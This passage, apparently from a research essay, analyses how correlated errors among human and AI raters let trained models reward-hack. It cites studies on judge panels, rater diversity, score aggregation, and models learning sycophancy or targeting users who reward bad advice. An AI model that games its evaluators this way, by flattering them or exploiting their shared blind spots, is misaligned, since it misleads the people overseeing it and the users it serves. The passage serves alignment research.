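s² × (1 − r) × (m − 1) / m

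If each of ten raters has an error variance of s², the expected squared difference between one rater's score and the panel's average is 0.90 s² when their errors are independent and 0.63 s² when the correlation between their errors is 0.3. Raters who share errors therefore agree more with one another, but their average is less accurate.

Some proposed defenses still rely on disagreement. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) lowers the reward where annotators disagree or where the system's own value estimates diverge. In simulations, this cut cases of reward hacking, in which a system earns reward without achieving the intended goal, by up to 93.6%. The human feedback came from three simulated annotators. The method assumes that larger errors come with more disagreement, which is reasonable for personalized exploits, because they divide a panel,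 but not for universal ones.

To find errors that raters share, developers need outside evidence, such as running a program or looking up a source. For example, one person with a ruler can compare the lengths of the lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion better than a hundred people judging by eye.

Outside evidence can be wrong too. Afrin and Shihab show that if researchers measure raters' errors against one imperfect standard, the standard's mistakes look like errors all the raters share. Researchers can avoid this by using two standards whose mistakes are unrelated and multiplying the errors measured against one by the errors measured against the other, so that the standards' mistakes average out.

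### Panels of AI judges

Most measurements of shared error concern AI models that judge other models' work. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine language models from seven developers three sets of 1,000 reasoning problems. In two of the sets, the task was to say whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The right answer was the one that most of 100 people had chosen.

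On the first set, the nine models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the panel equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. The majority was right 72% of the time, compared with a predicted 94% for independent judges of the same ability. All nine agreed on 319 problems and were wrong on 9% of them. If their errors had been independent, they would have been wrong on about 0.02%.

Choosing models from different developers hardly helped. The correlation averaged 0.44 for two models from the same developer and 0.39 for models from different ones. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the overall average to 0.46. All but one of the more elaborate ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy predicted for independent judges. The exception was unstable, doing better on one task and worse on another.

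Afrin and Shihab tested a panel of five AI judges by using their scores to pick one of 32 answers to each of 120 math problems. The answer with the highest average score was right for 10% of the problems, although at least one of the 32 was right for 37%. Panels of five picked the right answer about 3 percentage points more often than single judges did. No other rule for combining the scores, including one that used the lowest score, was clearly better or worse than the average. Only 3% of the model-written answers were right, so the test could detect only large differences between rules.

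The same mathematics applies to human raters, but their errors may be less correlated than those of language models, which learn from much of the same text. People have more varied experience and also make careless mistakes that nobody else shares.

In practice, a system in training usually searches for outputs that score well with a reward model, not with the raters themselves. A larger panel gives the reward model better examples to learn from, but the model can still wrongly score outputs unlike any that the panel rated.

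### How much human raters' errors overlap

Kohli estimates that ten people answering the same problems are equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent raters. This implies an error correlation between 0.08 and 0.16, well below that of the AI judges. But the estimate probably understates how much people's errors overlap, because the majority answer counted as correct. An error made by most people, which is what a universal exploit is meant to produce, would therefore not count as an error.

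Other datasets measure agreement between raters, which sets a rough limit on shared error. In *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), 123 Americans, chosen to balance age and ethnic groups, each judged the safety of the same 350 conversations. People had tried to provoke a chatbot into giving unsafe answers in these conversations. The researchers removed 19 raters for poor work, such as giving every conversation the same label, which left 104. Most such projects use only three to five raters per conversation.

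*Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) reports low agreement on these ratings, 0.24 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Raters can agree because they recognize real differences in safety or because they make the same errors. If all the agreement came from shared errors, the correlation between raters' errors would be about 0.24, so this is the approximate upper limit. The limit may be somewhat higher, because some raters are stricter about everything, which lowers agreement without changing which output scores best.

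That still leaves a wide range, since the 104 raters would be equivalent to only four independent raters at a correlation of 0.24 but 17 at 0.05. The limit also applies only to ordinary conversations, not to outputs a system has optimized to please these raters.

### What demographic diversity adds

Recruiting raters from different groups reduces shared error only if the groups make different errors. In the DICES data, age, gender and ethnicity predicted ratings only weakly, although *Modeling Annotator Disagreement* found stronger links between demographics and ratings of politeness and toxicity.

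Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *Are we chasing ghosts?*, looked for comments that divided raters into opposing groups and tested whether demographics explained the division. Ethnicity and gender often had statistically significant effects, but in the two DICES datasets these ranged only from −0.13 to 0.09 on a scale from −1 to 1. Most of the conversations in those datasets did not divide raters. About 20 raters per item were enough to measure such divisions.

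Groups can also look alike on average while disagreeing about particular outputs. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), 550 raters, mostly from the United States and Britain, chose between actions in everyday situations. Demographic groups favored actions showing a given trait at about the same rate. But Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos point out that opposite disagreements on different items can cancel out in such averages.

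In *Demographically diverse crowds are typically not much wiser than homogeneous crowds*, Stephanie de Oliveira Chen and Richard Nisbett describe three conditions that must hold for demographic diversity to make small crowds more accurate. Group membership must predict people's judgments, its effect must be at least moderate, and the groups' average estimates must lie on opposite sides of the truth. Their seven surveys rarely met all three conditions. Mixed crowds of eight did about as well as crowds from one group on tasks that included predicting the score of a football game, according to the University of Michigan's *Diversity only marginally boosts accuracy of group’s predictions* (2018).

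Exploits make the third condition especially hard to meet, because they push people in a chosen direction. If a trick raises one group's scores by 10 points and another's by 4, a panel drawn equally from both overrates the output by 7 points, while a panel drawn only from the second group overrates it by 4. Mixing groups cancels the error only if the trick pushes them in opposite directions, and reduces it if one group resists. In the replication projects, familiar judgment biases were mostly about as strong in less Western samples as in more Western ones, which gives little reason to expect either for those biases.

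A more varied panel can even be less accurate. *The Curious Anomaly of Skewed Judgment Distributions and Systematic Error* discusses an identity that people often cite in favor of diversity:

squared error of the average = average squared error of individuals − variance of their estimates

A more diverse panel isn't always more accurate, because a rater who increases the variance on the right may also be further from the truth. If two raters are both 4 points too high, their average is 4 points too high. Replacing one of them with someone who is 14 points too high raises the variance from 0 to 25, but the average is then 9 points too high.

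Demographic diversity is more useful when raters from a group know something that other raters don't. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos give the example of coded insults that only the targeted minority recognizes. Such knowledge may matter more than a general difference in outlook.

### Varying how people judge

Developers can also vary how raters reach their judgments. In *Enhancing the Wisdom of the Crowd With Cognitive-Process Diversity*, Keck and Tang (2020) asked 152 people to date 40 historical events. They told some to answer by intuition within seven seconds per question, told others to reason carefully without a time limit, and gave a control group no instructions.

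| Crowd | Correlation between two people's errors | Average error of a crowd of 48, in years |
|---|---|---|
| Careful reasoning | 0.18 | 88 |
| Intuition | 0.07 | 82 |
| No instructions | 0.16 | 79 |
| Half reasoning, half intuition | −0.03 between the halves | 52 |

The mixed crowd was the most accurate, although neither method alone was clearly better than the other. The same was true for forecasts of soccer games and estimates of people's weight from photographs. As with the AI judges, people who reasoned carefully were more likely to share errors than people who did not.

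Raters of AI outputs could differ in similar ways. One might judge an answer on first impression, another might check its sources, and a third might look for the best objection to it. An answer that relies on confident wording to mislead raters would also have to pass the source check. But nobody in these experiments was trying to mislead the crowd, and a system that searches for high scores may still find outputs that pass every check.

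### What a model learned from 1,500 people

A large and varied pool of raters does not stop a model from learning to flatter. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) collected ratings of chatbot replies from 1,500 people in 75 countries. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) used those ratings to train two versions of a Llama model. One learned from everyone's ratings together, and the other also learned each person's preferences. Two years after the first study, 530 of its participants returned and talked with four models without knowing which was which: the two trained versions, the original model, and one that was given a description of the participant.

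On a 100-point scale, participants rated the version trained on pooled data 4.3 points higher than the original model, and the personalized version another 1.5 points higher. Most of the gain therefore came from preferences people shared.

The raters' shared preferences were partly a taste for flattery. On a scale from 1 to 10, an AI grader scored the two newly trained versions 0.5 points higher than the other models for sycophancy and 0.6 points higher for acting like a friend. When replies were equally long and alike in the other measured traits, each additional point of sycophancy was associated with a rating 2.2 points higher. Flattery is the kind of input that could serve as a universal exploit, although people who prefer a flattering reply are not necessarily misled by it.

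The experiment tested a diverse pool of raters rather than a panel. Each participant rated replies to their own messages, so no reply had to please several people.

Simulated raters are a poor substitute for a panel of real people, though they would be cheaper. When Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o play each participant, it ranked the four models in nearly the right order overall but picked the participant's favorite only 32% to 40% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. The simulated participants were also much more alike than the real ones.

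### When each output has only one rater

A personalized exploit achieves little if the whole panel scores the same output. If a trick raises one rater's score by 5 points and doesn't affect the other nine, the panel's average rises by only half a point. A system could get around this by putting a trick for each rater into a long answer. Choosing new raters for each output makes this harder, because the tricks then have to work on people the system has not learned about.

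A diverse pool of raters offers no protection if only one person rates each output and the system can recognize that person, because every trick then earns the full 5 points. This applies to chatbots that learn from their users' thumbs-up clicks, since each reply goes to the person it was written for. In simulations by Williams and colleagues, a model trained on such feedback singled out the 2% of users who rewarded bad advice.

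If the system can't recognize the rater, having one person rate each output has much the same effect as using a very large panel, because over many outputs the ratings reflect a trick's average effect on the whole population. A minority with strong preferences can still shift that average, as the validation-seekers did in Zhang and colleagues' simulation.

Developers could have strangers rate each reply instead of asking the user, but strangers may not know whether personal advice suits that user. Developers could also hide information about the user from the model, but this would make its advice less useful. With ten raters per output instead of one, developers can get only a tenth as many outputs rated on the same budget.

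### Average, median or lowest score

Developers who collect several ratings of each output can choose how to combine them. The table compares four rules for a panel of ten raters. The last rule subtracts the standard deviation of the scores from their average, so it penalizes disagreement.

| Output | Scores | Average | Median | Lowest | Average minus standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
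| Plain, honest answer | ten 7s | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Flatters two easily swayed raters | two 10s, eight 6.5s | 7.2 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 5.8 |
| Exploit that works on everyone | ten 9s | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Divides the panel | eight 9s, two 3s | 7.8 | 9 | 3 | 5.4 |

When the raters' scores are averaged, two easily swayed raters are enough to make flattery score higher than the honest answer. The other three rules prevent this, but none of the four stops the exploit that works on everyone.

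The rules differ most on the output that divides the panel, and the right choice depends on why the two raters object. If they noticed a false claim that the other eight missed, the lowest score is the best guide and the median hides the problem. But if the answer is excellent and they only dislike its politics, the lowest-score rule rejects a good output.

Aroyo and colleagues treat disagreement about safety as a sign of different experiences and values, not as error to remove. This is a good reason not to penalize disagreement in general. It also complicates the mathematics above, which assumes that every output has one true quality. If people want different things from a chatbot, part of the error term in the formula is a real difference in how well an output serves them.

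A lowest-score rule works well against exploits that mislead many people but not quite everyone. If a trick has an independent 80% chance of misleading each rater, all ten will fall for it only 11% of the time. If the chance is 95%, all ten will fall for it 60% of the time. The rule also gives any careless or hostile rater a veto, and it rewards bland answers that nobody objects to. It is also less precise than taking the median or average. If rater errors are independent and normally distributed, the standard deviation of the lowest of ten scores is 0.59 times that of a single rater's score, compared with 0.37 times for the median and 0.32 times for the average.

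Developers could avoid part of this trade-off by asking raters about facts and taste separately. They could reject a factual claim on the basis of a single documented objection and use the panel's average or median rating for matters of taste.

### Testing whether exploits transfer within a panel

Wahi argues that developers should test whether an exploit that works on one evaluator in a panel also works on others, and how good the panel's chosen outputs are, as well as how well the evaluators agree. Different evaluators may still share a preference for long answers or familiar phrases. In one case Wahi describes, an AI judge accepted 23% of a model's explanations before an automated change to the model's instructions and 80% afterward. The model had adopted the judge's preferred vocabulary but was no more precise at finding defects.

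Developers could test a panel of human raters by optimizing outputs against one half and showing them to the other half. Many of the outputs should be ones the developers know to be wrong, because otherwise a high score from the second half might just mean that the outputs are good. If the panel has ten members, errors are normally distributed and the correlation between any two raters' errors is 0.3, about 68% of the first half's overrating should carry over to the second half, compared with none if the errors are independent.

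In the experiments by Wen and colleagues, which came close to such a test, new evaluators accepted most of the trained model's wrong answers to reading questions. More evaluators of the same kind would not have fixed this, but more than three minutes per answer might have helped.
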